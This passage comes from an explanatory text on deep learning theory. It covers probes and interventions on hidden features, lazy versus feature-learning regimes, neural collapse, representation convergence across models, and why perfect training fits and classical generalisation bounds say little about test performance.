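The most useful finding was that copying the layers and then training the whole network on the new task, instead of freezing the copied layers, gave better accuracy on new images than starting from random weights. The advantage lasted through the further training. Developers have relied on this since, because they can train once on a large labelled collection and reuse the features where labels are scarce.

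Transfer shows that a layer contains something generally useful, but does not identify it. To find out whether a particular property, such as a person's generation or the angle of an edge, is present in the hidden activity, researchers need a more specific test.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a suspected property from a network's hidden activity, while the network itself stays fixed. For the family-tree network, a probe would take a person's six hidden values and predict their generation as 1, 2 or 3. If it succeeds on people left out of the probe's training, those six values contain information about generation. cybertronai suggests probing as a next step because no single unit in the replication matched a single feature.

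Success means little if the probe is too powerful. As long as the 24 people have different codes, a sufficiently flexible probe can reproduce any division of them into two groups, even a random one. A linear probe only compares a weighted sum of the six values with a threshold. There are about 16.8 million ways to divide 24 people into two labelled groups, and if their codes have no special arrangement, a linear probe can reproduce fewer than 2% of them. Its success at separating English from Italians would therefore be hard to attribute to chance. For comparison, researchers often run the same probe on random labels or on an untrained network. The untrained network matters because random weights preserve a good deal of information about the input, and in extremely wide networks training barely changes the hidden features.

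A restricted probe can also miss information that is present in a hidden layer. Unit 2 of Hinton's network has an intermediate level for the middle generation. A linear probe on that unit alone could pick out the oldest or the youngest generation, but not the middle one, because no single threshold separates the middle from both ends.

The more serious difficulty is that a network can contain information it doesn't use. In the symmetry detector, for example, the two end units differ in 32 rows. In those rows, the first hidden unit comes on if the 1 is at the left end, and the second comes on if it is at the right end. A probe on the hidden units would therefore identify the end perfectly. But both hidden units suppress the output equally, so the output depends on one of them being on, and swapping their values doesn't change it.

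Image networks may contain a very large amount of unused information. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, searched for natural-looking images that produce a given pattern of hidden activity. They found that several layers retain photographically accurate information about the original image. A good enough probe of such a layer could probably recover almost anything visible in the photograph, whether or not it affects the classification.

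### Interventions

Researchers find out whether a network uses a feature through an intervention, in which they change the hidden activity while the network is running and watch the output. In the symmetry detector, the row 100000 turns on the first hidden unit, and the output correctly stays off. If someone sets that hidden unit to 0, nothing suppresses the output, and the network classifies the row as symmetrical. This shows that the hidden unit's activity helps cause the answer, which no probe could have established.

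Interventions can still miss a feature that the network uses. Hinton noticed that weight decay sometimes gives two units nearly the same weights, each half as large as one unit would need alone, because two half-sized weights have a smaller sum of squares than one full-sized weight. Switching off one of the pair may leave enough signal to keep the output on the same side of its threshold, so someone who tested the units one at a time could conclude that neither matters. An intervention can also miss a feature if the unit is already off for the chosen input. For example, switching off the first hidden unit of the symmetry detector doesn't change the output for 000001, because that input leaves the unit off.

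They can also produce effects that reveal little about normal operation. No row fully turns on both hidden units of the symmetry detector at once, since their inputs always have opposite signs. Forcing both on lowers the output, but the network never computes anything that way. In larger networks it is much harder to know which combinations of activity occur naturally. One remedy is to copy in activity that the network produced for another real input, but this may carry other features along with the intended one, and any of them could have caused the change.

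Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this kind of replacement in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model released in 2024, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it continued with "Austin". Texas appears in neither the sentence nor the next word, much as generation appears in neither the questions nor the answers about Colin. The researchers found hidden features that represent Texas and replaced them with features for California taken from a similar sentence. The model then answered "Sacramento".

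The result is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step about the state and did not simply associate Dallas with Austin. It differs from the family-tree case because "Texas" is common in the training text, so it was often a label, though not in this sentence. Finding the features was also much harder than reading 24 weights, because the researchers had to train a second network to imitate the model's hidden layers in a more readable form. They report that their methods gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

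## When fitting changes the representation and when it does not

Training gave the family-tree network and AlexNet hidden features that suited their tasks. But a network can also fit its labels while its hidden features stay about as random as they were at the start. The simplest way to do this is to freeze the hidden layers at their random starting weights and train only the output weights. Each hidden unit is then a fixed function of the input, and training is ordinary linear regression on those functions. Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) point out in *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks* that a large enough random layer supports a vast range of tasks this way. In extremely wide networks, the hidden features can also stay nearly as random as they started, even when training can change every weight.

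### Regression on fixed features

If the parameters stay close to their starting values θ₀, a straight-line approximation describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σⱼ gⱼ(x)(θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ)

Here gⱼ(x) is the derivative of the output at x with respect to parameter j, computed before training starts. These derivatives may depend on x in a complicated way, but they don't change during training. They act as fixed features, one for each parameter, and training only adjusts their coefficients.

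Suppose gradient descent takes one step on an example (x′, y′), with half the squared error as the loss. Parameter j changes by −η(f(x′) − y′)gⱼ(x′). Putting this into the approximation gives the change in the output at any other input x:

Δf(x) = −η K(x, x′)(f(x′) − y′), where K(x, x′) = Σⱼ gⱼ(x)gⱼ(x′)

The function K, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a correction at x′ also changes the output at x. With squared loss and small steps, the kernel and the training labels determine the whole course of training. Simon and colleagues credit this result to Jacot and colleagues (2018).

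We can check the formula on the two-unit network from the worked example of back-propagation. For positive inputs, the derivatives of its output with respect to the four weights are 0.5x, 0.25x, x and −x, so K(x, x′) = 2.3125xx′. With the example's input of 2, error of −1 and learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives a rise of 0.925, to 1.425. The output actually rose to 1.445. For a negative input both hidden units are off, so K is zero and the step leaves the output unchanged.

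But that step changes the weights, and the kernel becomes 2.605xx′, so the features of a network this small don't stay fixed for long.

### Width, output scale and starting weights

Suppose a network has n hidden units, weights of about 1, and an output equal to the sum of the units' contributions divided by √n. Moving one weight by δ changes the output by roughly δ/√n. If one weight in every unit moves by δ in the helpful direction, the output changes by roughly √n × δ. To change the output by 1, each of these weights needs to move by only about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units. The hidden features therefore barely change, and the linear approximation around the initial weights holds throughout training. This is the fixed-feature regime, also called "lazy".

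If we divide the sum by n instead, the same movement changes the output by only δ, so each weight has to move by about 1 however wide the network is, and the hidden features change with it. This is the feature-learning or "rich" regime. Great width therefore freezes the features only under the usual scaling. The alternative scaling extends to deep networks. According to Simon and colleagues, it also keeps the best learning rate nearly constant as the network gets wider, so developers can find that rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

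The scale of the output affects how much the hidden weights change, whatever the network's width. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to match a target made of three ReLU units. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the hidden weights grew and turned towards the three directions in the target. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, but the loss still fell because a large multiplier turns tiny changes in the weights into large changes in the output.

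Large starting weights also favour fixed features, and very small ones favour learned features. A real network can be anywhere in between. Simon and colleagues mention evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which starts from weights that are already useful, happens close to the linearised regime.

### The smallest deep model

In the feature-learning regime, the features and the weights on them change together. Li and Lin (2025), in *Supporting Evidence for the Adaptive Feature Program Across Diverse Models*, note that this joint training usually has no exact solution. One model that does have one is

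ŷ = abx

where bx is the value of a single hidden unit and a is the output weight. It can only represent straight lines through zero, so the second weight adds nothing to what the model can express. It does change how the model learns.

Let the inputs have an average square of 1, and let s be the average of xy, the strength of the input-label correlation. The best slope is then s. For half the average squared error and very small steps, gradient descent follows

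da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

Write u for the slope ab. By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start equal they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Progress is slow while u is small, because each weight's derivative is multiplied by the other weight. It speeds up as u grows, then slows as u approaches s. A one-layer model, ŷ = ux, follows du/dt = s − u instead, so it has no slow start. Starting from u = 0.01, the slope reaches half its final value at the following times.

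| Correlation s | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 3.89 | 0.67 |

The one-layer model learns the strong and the weak correlation at the same rate, but in the two-layer model the weak one is only 19% learned when the strong one is 99% learned. A smaller starting value makes the steps sharper. With u = 0.0001 at the start, the weak correlation is still less than 1% learned when the strong one reaches 99%.

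Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that the same thing happens in deep linear networks, which have many inputs, outputs and layers but no non-linear function. As Simon and colleagues summarise the result, the table of correlations between inputs and labels can be split into independent patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with these patterns, each pattern follows its own equation, and the network learns the strongest patterns first. The exact result depends on these assumptions, but non-linear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complicated ones.

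The small model can also show the fixed-feature regime. If a starts at 0 and b at 10, the output is initially zero, so the starting fit is as good as before. But a² + b² stays almost exactly at 100, so both correlations are half learned at time 0.007 instead of one after the other. For s = 2, the output weight a rises to about 0.2 while b goes from 10 to 10.002, a 0.02% change in the hidden unit.

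### Tasks that need learned features

Fixed features are enough for some tasks, but they do badly on sparse parity, where the label is the parity of k of the d inputs and the learner doesn't know which k. If the values are written as 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, the label is the product of those k inputs.

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, trained a network with 512 ReLU hidden units on a version with d = 35 and k = 4. There are 52,360 ways to choose four inputs out of 35. The products for different choices are uncorrelated, so partial knowledge of one gives no information about another.

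This is why a fixed kernel fails. If the output starts at zero, regression on n examples can only produce weighted sums of the n functions K(x, x₁) to K(x, xₙ), and these functions are the same whichever four inputs matter. The n functions can account for at most n/52,360 of the variation in the labels, averaged over the possible targets, which is less than 2% with 1,000 examples.

Göring and colleagues found that the trained network began to learn the target abruptly, between 100 and 1,000 examples, while the fixed-kernel model improved smoothly. After the change, just 9 of the 512 hidden units had a strong connection to the target. In those nine, the weights from the four relevant inputs were much larger than those from the other 31.

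Their explanation is a feedback loop. All the units receive the same errors, but a unit that starts in slightly better alignment with the target gets larger updates, which improve its alignment further. As that unit fits the labels, the errors shrink, and weight decay becomes the main influence on the other units. To test this, they built a simplified theory in which every unit responds only to the average of the others. It roughly predicted when learning would start but greatly underestimated the improvement afterwards. Once they added a way to favour individual inputs, the theory matched the trained networks closely. They tested only two-layer networks and tasks where few inputs matter, and these conditions suit the explanation.

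To learn the parity of two out of d inputs with a test error of ε, any fixed kernel needs about d²/ε examples, while a network that learns features can manage with about d/ε, according to *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes* (2022). For 1,000 inputs and an error of 10%, ignoring constants, that is ten million examples for the kernel and ten thousand for the network. The d² factor is unsurprising, since there are about d²/2 pairs of inputs to choose from. The lower figure calls for some caution, because the paper's proof of it uses a simplified and computationally inefficient form of training.

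The advantage of learning features isn't limited to parity, which is an artificial task. In an experiment in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022), the label was the sum of a quadratic and a higher-degree function of a single weighted sum of the inputs. A network with 100 hidden units learned the whole target, while models with random or linearised features fitted only the quadratic part, even with 1,000 units. A network that learns features can find the one direction that matters and fit a curve along it, whereas a fixed kernel has to fit a high-degree function in every direction. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) constructs a task with an even larger gap, which gradient descent solves with zero error and on which the tangent kernel does barely better than guessing.

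Width can help with feature learning too. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) shows that wider networks can learn sparse parity from fewer examples, because with more random units, at least one is more likely to start out well aligned. This benefit is separate from the way spare units help training get around local minima.

### What the first layer amplifies

In the parity network, the inputs that mattered ended up with large weights. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024) proposed a general formula for this, the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer). If W is the table of first-layer weights, then after training

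WᵀW ∝ average over inputs of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

where ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each input, not each parameter. On the left, the diagonal entry for an input is the sum of its squared weights into the hidden units. On the right, it is the average squared sensitivity of the output to that input. The formula therefore claims that the first layer amplifies each input in proportion to its effect on the output. The other entries extend the claim to combinations of inputs.

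The formula is exact in a two-layer linear network whose weights start near zero. If the trained function is 3x₁ + 4x₂, its derivatives are 3 and 4 everywhere, so the right-hand side is a matrix with 9 and 16 on the diagonal and 12 elsewhere. Training makes WᵀW equal to one fifth of that matrix. In the fixed-feature regime, W stays near its random starting values, so the first layer amplifies all inputs about equally, including those that do not affect the output.

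For other networks the formula is a rule of thumb. Simon and colleagues call it inexact but often strikingly accurate, especially for the directions that the first layer amplifies most. They know of only partial explanations for this. The formula relates two properties of a trained network, so a match between them can't by itself show that one produced the other.

### What the last layer discards

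Papyan and colleagues observed a pattern in classifiers in 2020 that they called neural collapse. Late in training, the final hidden layer gives nearly the same representation to every training example of a class, and the class averages spread out until they are all the same distance apart. With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle, and with four they form a regular tetrahedron.

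Both parts follow from the loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the correct class's score relative to the others, and it falls as that score rises. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so the solution with the lowest total loss puts all the available separation between classes and none within them. Simon and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues later proved this arrangement is optimal for cross-entropy with a little weight decay.

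Training with the label "dog" thus favours discarding the dog's breed and pose and the background, unless they help to tell dogs from other classes. Farrell and colleagues call a representation exclusive when it keeps only what the task requires. They describe a task of sorting pictures of trees by leafiness in one context and branchiness in another, so each property is irrelevant half the time. A network trained on a simplified version suppressed the irrelevant property more strongly when its starting weights were smaller, as expected from the two regimes.

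Complete collapse would prevent transfer to tasks that depend on differences within a class. If someone reused the final layer of a dog-and-cat classifier to identify dog breeds, all the dogs would have the same representation, so no classifier placed on top could do better than guess. Equal spacing also removes similarities between classes, so in a network with classes for cats, dogs and lorries, cats would be no closer to dogs than to lorries. Collapse does no harm if the new task only regroups the old classes, and it may even help, because one example of each old class is as good as many.

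Real networks rarely reach that limit, and new images may not collapse as tightly as training images do. Classes also separate gradually from layer to layer, so earlier layers keep more information that the labels don't capture. This fits the findings that later layers of image networks transfer less well and that retraining the copied layers helps. But those experiments did not measure collapse, so they can't show that it was the cause.

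### Whether different models learn the same representation

If features come from the task and the data, two networks trained on similar data should end up with similar features. Huh and colleagues (2024) made a much stronger claim, which they call the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They propose that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one model has seen only text and another only images.

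Their main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others whose representations in an image model were closest to its own. They did the same for its caption in a language model and counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models had more neighbours in common with image models.

Similarity between two networks' representations does not alone show that either network learned its features. In a very wide layer with random weights, the similarity between two inputs is an average over so many units that the particular weights hardly matter, so two such layers agree closely on how similar the inputs are, even without training. Simon and colleagues give this as one of several explanations for convergence, along with structure shared by different kinds of data.

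The choice of measure also matters. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' tables of similarities between all the items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend with CKA. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found a strong trend in the raw scores but showed that much of it was an artefact. Wider representations get higher CKA scores by chance when there are few items. Deeper models also get higher scores by chance, because researchers usually report the best match between layers and deeper models have more layers to compare.

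They corrected for both by shuffling the pairing between pictures and captions, recomputing the best match many times, and counting only the similarity above that baseline. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

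*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the two measures in this comparison differ in two ways, since neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The overlap between models' trees also grew with model size, so the paper argues that convergence is not just local.

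That argument is weaker than it looks, because the minimum spanning tree is partly another measure of neighbours. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This may be why the two scores had a correlation of 0.968 across the model pairs.

Their result on distances is more convincing. They reduced the credit for a shared link when its length differed between the two models. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference cuts the credit to about 39%, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell below 6%. Some fall was inevitable, as You and colleagues acknowledge, but the tendency for agreement to increase with model size also weakened.

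A more basic problem is the small number of items. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more items. The overlap between an image model and a language model dropped from 0.135, or between one and two neighbours in ten, to 0.008 with 15 million items. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data did not show this drop. With that many items, the nearest neighbours in an image model may be cars in the same pose, while those in a language model may be captions that name the same make.

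An overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance, and agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood with the collection, keeping it at 1% of the items. This suggests that the models share broad categories but organise the contents of each category differently. It also weakens the idea that the remaining agreement is local, since ten items out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection. Agreement rose with better language models, but this trend levelled off for recent ones.

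Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank such measures by how much agreement they require. Neighbour overlap is among the least strict, and the convergence that Huh and colleagues claimed would require agreement on the strictest. The evidence so far supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which image and language models come to group roughly the same things together. Similar behaviour does not show that representations match, because Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models remained functionally similar although their internal representations did not align.

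## Why a perfect fit to the training data is weak evidence

Training a large network usually ends with a perfect or nearly perfect fit, whether or not the features change. Such a fit is weak evidence that the network has learned the task. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, tested whether a good fit shows learning by training networks on random labels, which have no pattern to learn.

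### Networks trained on random labels

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and ships, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with a class drawn at random and kept those labels throughout training. They left the networks, optimiser and learning rates unchanged. Since the new labels have no connection with the images, no method trained on them can be expected to exceed 10% accuracy on the test images.

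| Network | Parameters | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three fully connected hidden layers | 1,735,178 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three fully connected hidden layers | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

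Inception, like AlexNet, is a convolutional network. The training accuracies are almost identical, but the test accuracies range from chance to 86%. Even with true labels, two networks that fit the training data perfectly had test accuracies of 86% and 52%.

Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the photographs with random pixels. The networks fitted those too, and started to do so sooner than with real photographs that had random labels, perhaps because two patterns of noise differ more than two photographs of cats do. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while the test error climbed steadily towards 90%. A training accuracy of 100% is therefore possible whether none, half or all of the labels are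 meaningless.

On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

Zhang and colleagues had turned off weight decay and similar restraints in these networks. But with weight decay and dropout (which disables random hidden units during training) turned on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels, although weight decay did stop the small AlexNet from fitting them. With true labels, removing all the restraints, including random alterations of the training images, lowered the ImageNet network's test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is still about 600 times better than chance.

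A network doesn't have to be very large to fit any set of labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that one hidden layer of ReLU units, with 2n + d weights in total, can fit any labels on n different examples with d input numbers each. Their construction turns each example into a single number, using the same d weights for every hidden unit, and sorts the examples by that number. The n hidden units switch on at thresholds placed just below successive examples, so the first example turns on one unit, the second two, and so on. One can then choose the n output weights in order, setting each to fit its own example without changing the outputs for earlier ones. For inputs 1, 2 and 3 with labels 1, 0 and 1, and thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the output weights are 2, −6 and 10. For CIFAR-10 images, cropped as in the experiment, the total is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small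 Inception network.

### Why the classical bounds became uninformative

Much of learning theory before this experiment sought an upper bound on the generalisation gap that would hold for every function in a family at once. If every function in the family has a small gap, so does the one that training selects. Whether this approach works depends on how well the family can fit noise, which has two standard measures.

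The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, one family contains the classifiers that cut a number line at one place and label either side + and the other −. This family can label two points in all four ways, but it can't label three points +, −, + from left to right, so its VC dimension is 2.

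Rademacher complexity measures how well the family matches random labels on average. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let the signs s₁ to sₙ be coin flips:

Rademacher complexity = average over the signs of max over h of (s₁h(x₁) + … + sₙh(xₙ))/n

Here h ranges over the functions in the family. On three points, the cut-the-line classifiers match six of the eight sign patterns perfectly and score 1/3 on the other two, so the average is 5/6. On 10,000 points, the average is at most 0.045. With high probability, the generalisation gap is no larger than this complexity plus a small term that shrinks as n grows. For a family this limited, a perfect fit to 10,000 points would be very strong evidence of low error on new data.

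A family that can fit every random labelling has a Rademacher complexity of 1. The bound then limits the gap to slightly more than 1, which is uninformative because error rates lie between 0 and 1. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines a bound as vacuous when it exceeds the largest possible loss.

The VC dimension is no better at predicting the gap between training and test accuracy. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), worst-case VC bounds for neural networks grow at least as fast as the number of parameters. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) estimate the VC dimension of image networks called ResNets, all trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their estimates are far too large to explain the measured gap, and they rise from 67 million for a network with 20 layers to 2.7 billion for one with 110, while the gap shrinks from 7.5 to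 5.8 percentage points.

Refining these measures cannot solve the problem as long as they ignore the labels. The small Inception network had a gap between training and test accuracy of about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the family of functions, the images and the training procedure were the same. Any bound that depends only on those three things must allow for a 90-point gap, even when the labels are true. Uniform stability, a measure of how much the result of training can change when one example changes, also ignores the labels, and Zhang and colleagues object to it for the same reason. The theorems are still true, but they give almost no information about networks of this size.

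### What a test set guarantees

A test set avoids the difficulty. If someone fixes a classifier first and then tries it on m independent new examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its test error differs from its expected error by t or more:

chance ≤ 2e^(−2mt²)

With m = 10,000, this chance is 5% when t is about 0.014. The Inception network's test error was 14.25%, so its expected error is between about 12.9% and 15.6%, with 95% confidence. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so the guarantee is equally strong for a network of any size.

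The inequality doesn't apply to the training error because training uses those same examples to choose the function. For the same reason, it doesn't apply to the best of 200 models picked by test score. If all 200 existed before anyone saw the scores, the usual correction is to allow each one a 200th of the 5% chance of failure. The margin then grows surprisingly little, from 1.4 points to 2.1, and for a million models it would be 3.0. If a developer instead looks at the scores and designs the next model in response, the calculation has to include every model they might have designed.

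Zhang and colleagues trained an ImageNet network without regularization. Its test accuracy reached 63.16% during training and later fell to 59.80%. They point out that showing rigorously that stopping at the peak is better would require a second, untouched test set, because the first was used to find the peak.

Like the perceptron's guarantee, this one lapses under distribution shift, when new inputs come from a different source.

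### Charging a function for its description

Training also chooses among candidates, so we can try applying the correction for choosing among 200 models to it. If each of the small Inception network's parameters takes 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of about 53 million candidates. With 50,000 training examples, the resulting bound on the gap is 19, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1.

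Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that the candidates don't need equal shares of the allowance for failure. Suppose we choose a code before seeing the data, and the code describes function h in K bits. If no description is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−K) for all the functions add up to at most 1. We can therefore allow each function a chance of δ × 2^(−K) of breaking its own limit, and the chance that any of them does so is at most δ. Putting this allowance into the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality and solving for the margin gives

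R ≤ R̂ + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2n)

R is the expected error and R̂ is the training error on n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every function at once, including the one that training selects. It depends on K, the length of the selected function's description, rather than on the size of the family. A function fixed in advance needs no description, so K is 0 and the formula becomes the guarantee for a test set.

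For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only if the network's description is no longer than about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. A typical network stored in the usual way takes megabytes, so the bound is useful only if someone can compress the trained network a great deal without ruining its fit.

A network that fits random labels can't have a short description. Anyone who has the images can run the network to recover the labels, so its description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the labels themselves. Random labels from ten classes take 50,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or about 166,000, and fewer than one in 500,000 sets of labels can be shortened by even 20 bits. With K = 166,000, the square root in the bound is 1.07, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be, because the true error is 0.9.

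So the same formula can give a useful limit for real labels and none for random ones. Wilson quotes a 2021 test from Zhang and colleagues, which says that a measure can't be a good measure of generalisation if it comes out the same on natural and randomised data. Description length passes this test, while VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail it. Wilson concludes that deep learning never required anyone to rethink generalisation, and adds that far simpler models, such as high-degree polynomials with a penalty on the higher terms, can also fit noise but still predict well on structured data.

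PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from single functions to collections of them. If many settings of the weights work equally well, we don't need to specify one exactly. Suppose a weight takes 8 bits to store, but half of its 256 possible values would work. One bit is then enough to specify which half. In general, the number of bits needed falls from K to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, one chosen before seeing the data and one concentrated on the settings that work.

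### How tight the bounds are

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) calculates bounds for real networks by making compression part of the training. The method keeps a network's random starting weights and trains only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix turns into adjustments to all the weights. It also rounds each number to one of a few values. For CIFAR-10, the list had 3,500 numbers with seven possible values each, so storing it takes at most about 9,800 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes.

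The result was a guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the compressed network's error on new images is at most 58.2%. Random guessing would have an error of 90%, so the bound is informative. It is much looser than a bound from a test set, partly because of the compression itself. For a compressed size of 1.2 kilobytes, Wilson's formula allows a gap of about 26 points between training error and error on new images, so the compressed network probably got about a third of its training images wrong.

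When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, the bound on test error rose to 100% no matter how they compressed the network. They also rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, which destroys the local structure that convolutional networks rely on. Convolutional networks then needed longer descriptions, while fully connected networks did not. The bounds are therefore sensitive to the structure that helps a network generalize, even though they are loose.

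Wilson also cites a much more impressive figure, an upper bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters, but Lotfi and colleagues obtained it differently. According to the supplement to *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, they trained a network on 80% of the training images and designed the code around that trained network, which gave it a description length of almost zero. They then computed the bound from the remaining 10,000 images, and got the best value when they did not train the network any further.

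The 16.6% bound is therefore essentially a test-set guarantee. Lotfi and colleagues call such a bound a variant of Hoeffding's inequality on a validation set, and they prefer the looser bounds because those cover the whole learning process. The 16.6% figure is correct, but it doesn't support Wilson's claim that description length explains why networks generalise. The evidence for that claim is the 58.2% bound. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet lowers it to 35.1%, but this bound covers only what the network learned from CIFAR-10, not its earlier training.

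On ImageNet, where random guessing gives an error of 99.9%, the bounds are barely informative. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first ones for networks of practical size and described them as far from tight. The best upper bound on error was then 96.5%, and four years later Lotfi and colleagues had lowered it to 93.5%.

The method also favours small networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better. The best CIFAR-10 bound came from a network with only slightly more parameters than training images. Lotfi and colleagues name this preference as a limitation. They found that bounds tightened as networks grew only over a limited range of widths, though Wilson lists their work among bounds that tighten with size. Wilson also cites later bounds for language models with billions of parameters, and these bounds do improve as the models grow.

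### What remains of the dispute

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which these enormous networks are simple. Description length is such a measure, and Wilson is right that the theory behind it is decades old. The random-label experiment therefore leaves most of learning theory intact and refutes only the part that judges a function by the family it belongs to.

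But description length accounts for a network's success only after someone has trained and compressed it. Many functions fit the true labels of CIFAR-10 perfectly, and most of them have no short description. The formula doesn't explain why gradient descent finds one with a short description, and Wilson himself calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. The formula also still guarantees only that the error is at most 58.2%, on a task where ordinary networks have an error of about 15%.

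Theorists were still trying to close this gap in 2026. Li and Xu measure a trained network by its features instead of its file size. Roughly, they count the independent directions that the hidden activity uses in each layer and multiply by the layer's width. In the ResNets, this measure fell from 8.8 million at 20 layers to 2.6 million at 110, so it changes with the measured gap, unlike the VC dimension.

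It is still far from a guarantee. Their bound on the gap is proportional to the square root of the measure divided by the number of examples. For the deepest network that is √(2.6 million/50,000), or about 7, so the bound is vacuous unless the constant in front, which the theorem doesn't specify, is very small. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the measure fell by a quarter as the networks got wider, while the gap varied between 1.6 and 2.2 points with no clear trend. Computing the bound from the training data alone also requires a condition on the features that they leave as an open problem.

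In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) ask which errors in the training labels can affect new predictions. They follow the tangent kernel as it changes during training and divide the possible errors on the training set into two parts. In one part, the reservoir, training never reduces the loss, and they prove that no error there can influence the output for any new input. In the other part, the signal channel, patterns that many examples share add up from step to step, while the quirks of single examples mostly cancel out across mini-batches. Unlike the fixed-kernel theory, their analysis applies when the features change.

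The proof about the reservoir applies only to errors that training has left in place. Under the paper's formula for squared loss, the reservoir is empty once a network fits every label exactly. The explanation of harmless perfect fits then has to come from the argument about mini-batches, which needs further assumptions. There is also some evidence that mini-batches aren't essential. Lotfi and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without them and got bounds of 74.7% and 75.3%.

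Researchers are still looking for tighter bounds, and *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) seeks them through the quality of a network's representations. Tighter bounds aren't needed to find out how well a particular network will do on more inputs of the same kind. Testing it on ten thousand fresh labelled examples will measure its accuracy to within 1.4 percentage points, though the test won't explain the result.

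### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, limits what can be guaranteed about a learner's average performance over all possible tasks, with every task counting equally. If there are two classes, exactly half of the possible labellings that agree with the training examples give an input outside the training set the first label, and half give it the second. Any prediction for that input is therefore wrong in half of them. Averaged over all tasks, every learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, including one that always predicts the opposite of what seems sensible.

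Wilson points out that one type of neural network has, over time, become dominant for images, text and much else. This contradicts the common inference that a learner which does well on one kind of problem must do badly on others, so that each field needs its own specialised methods.

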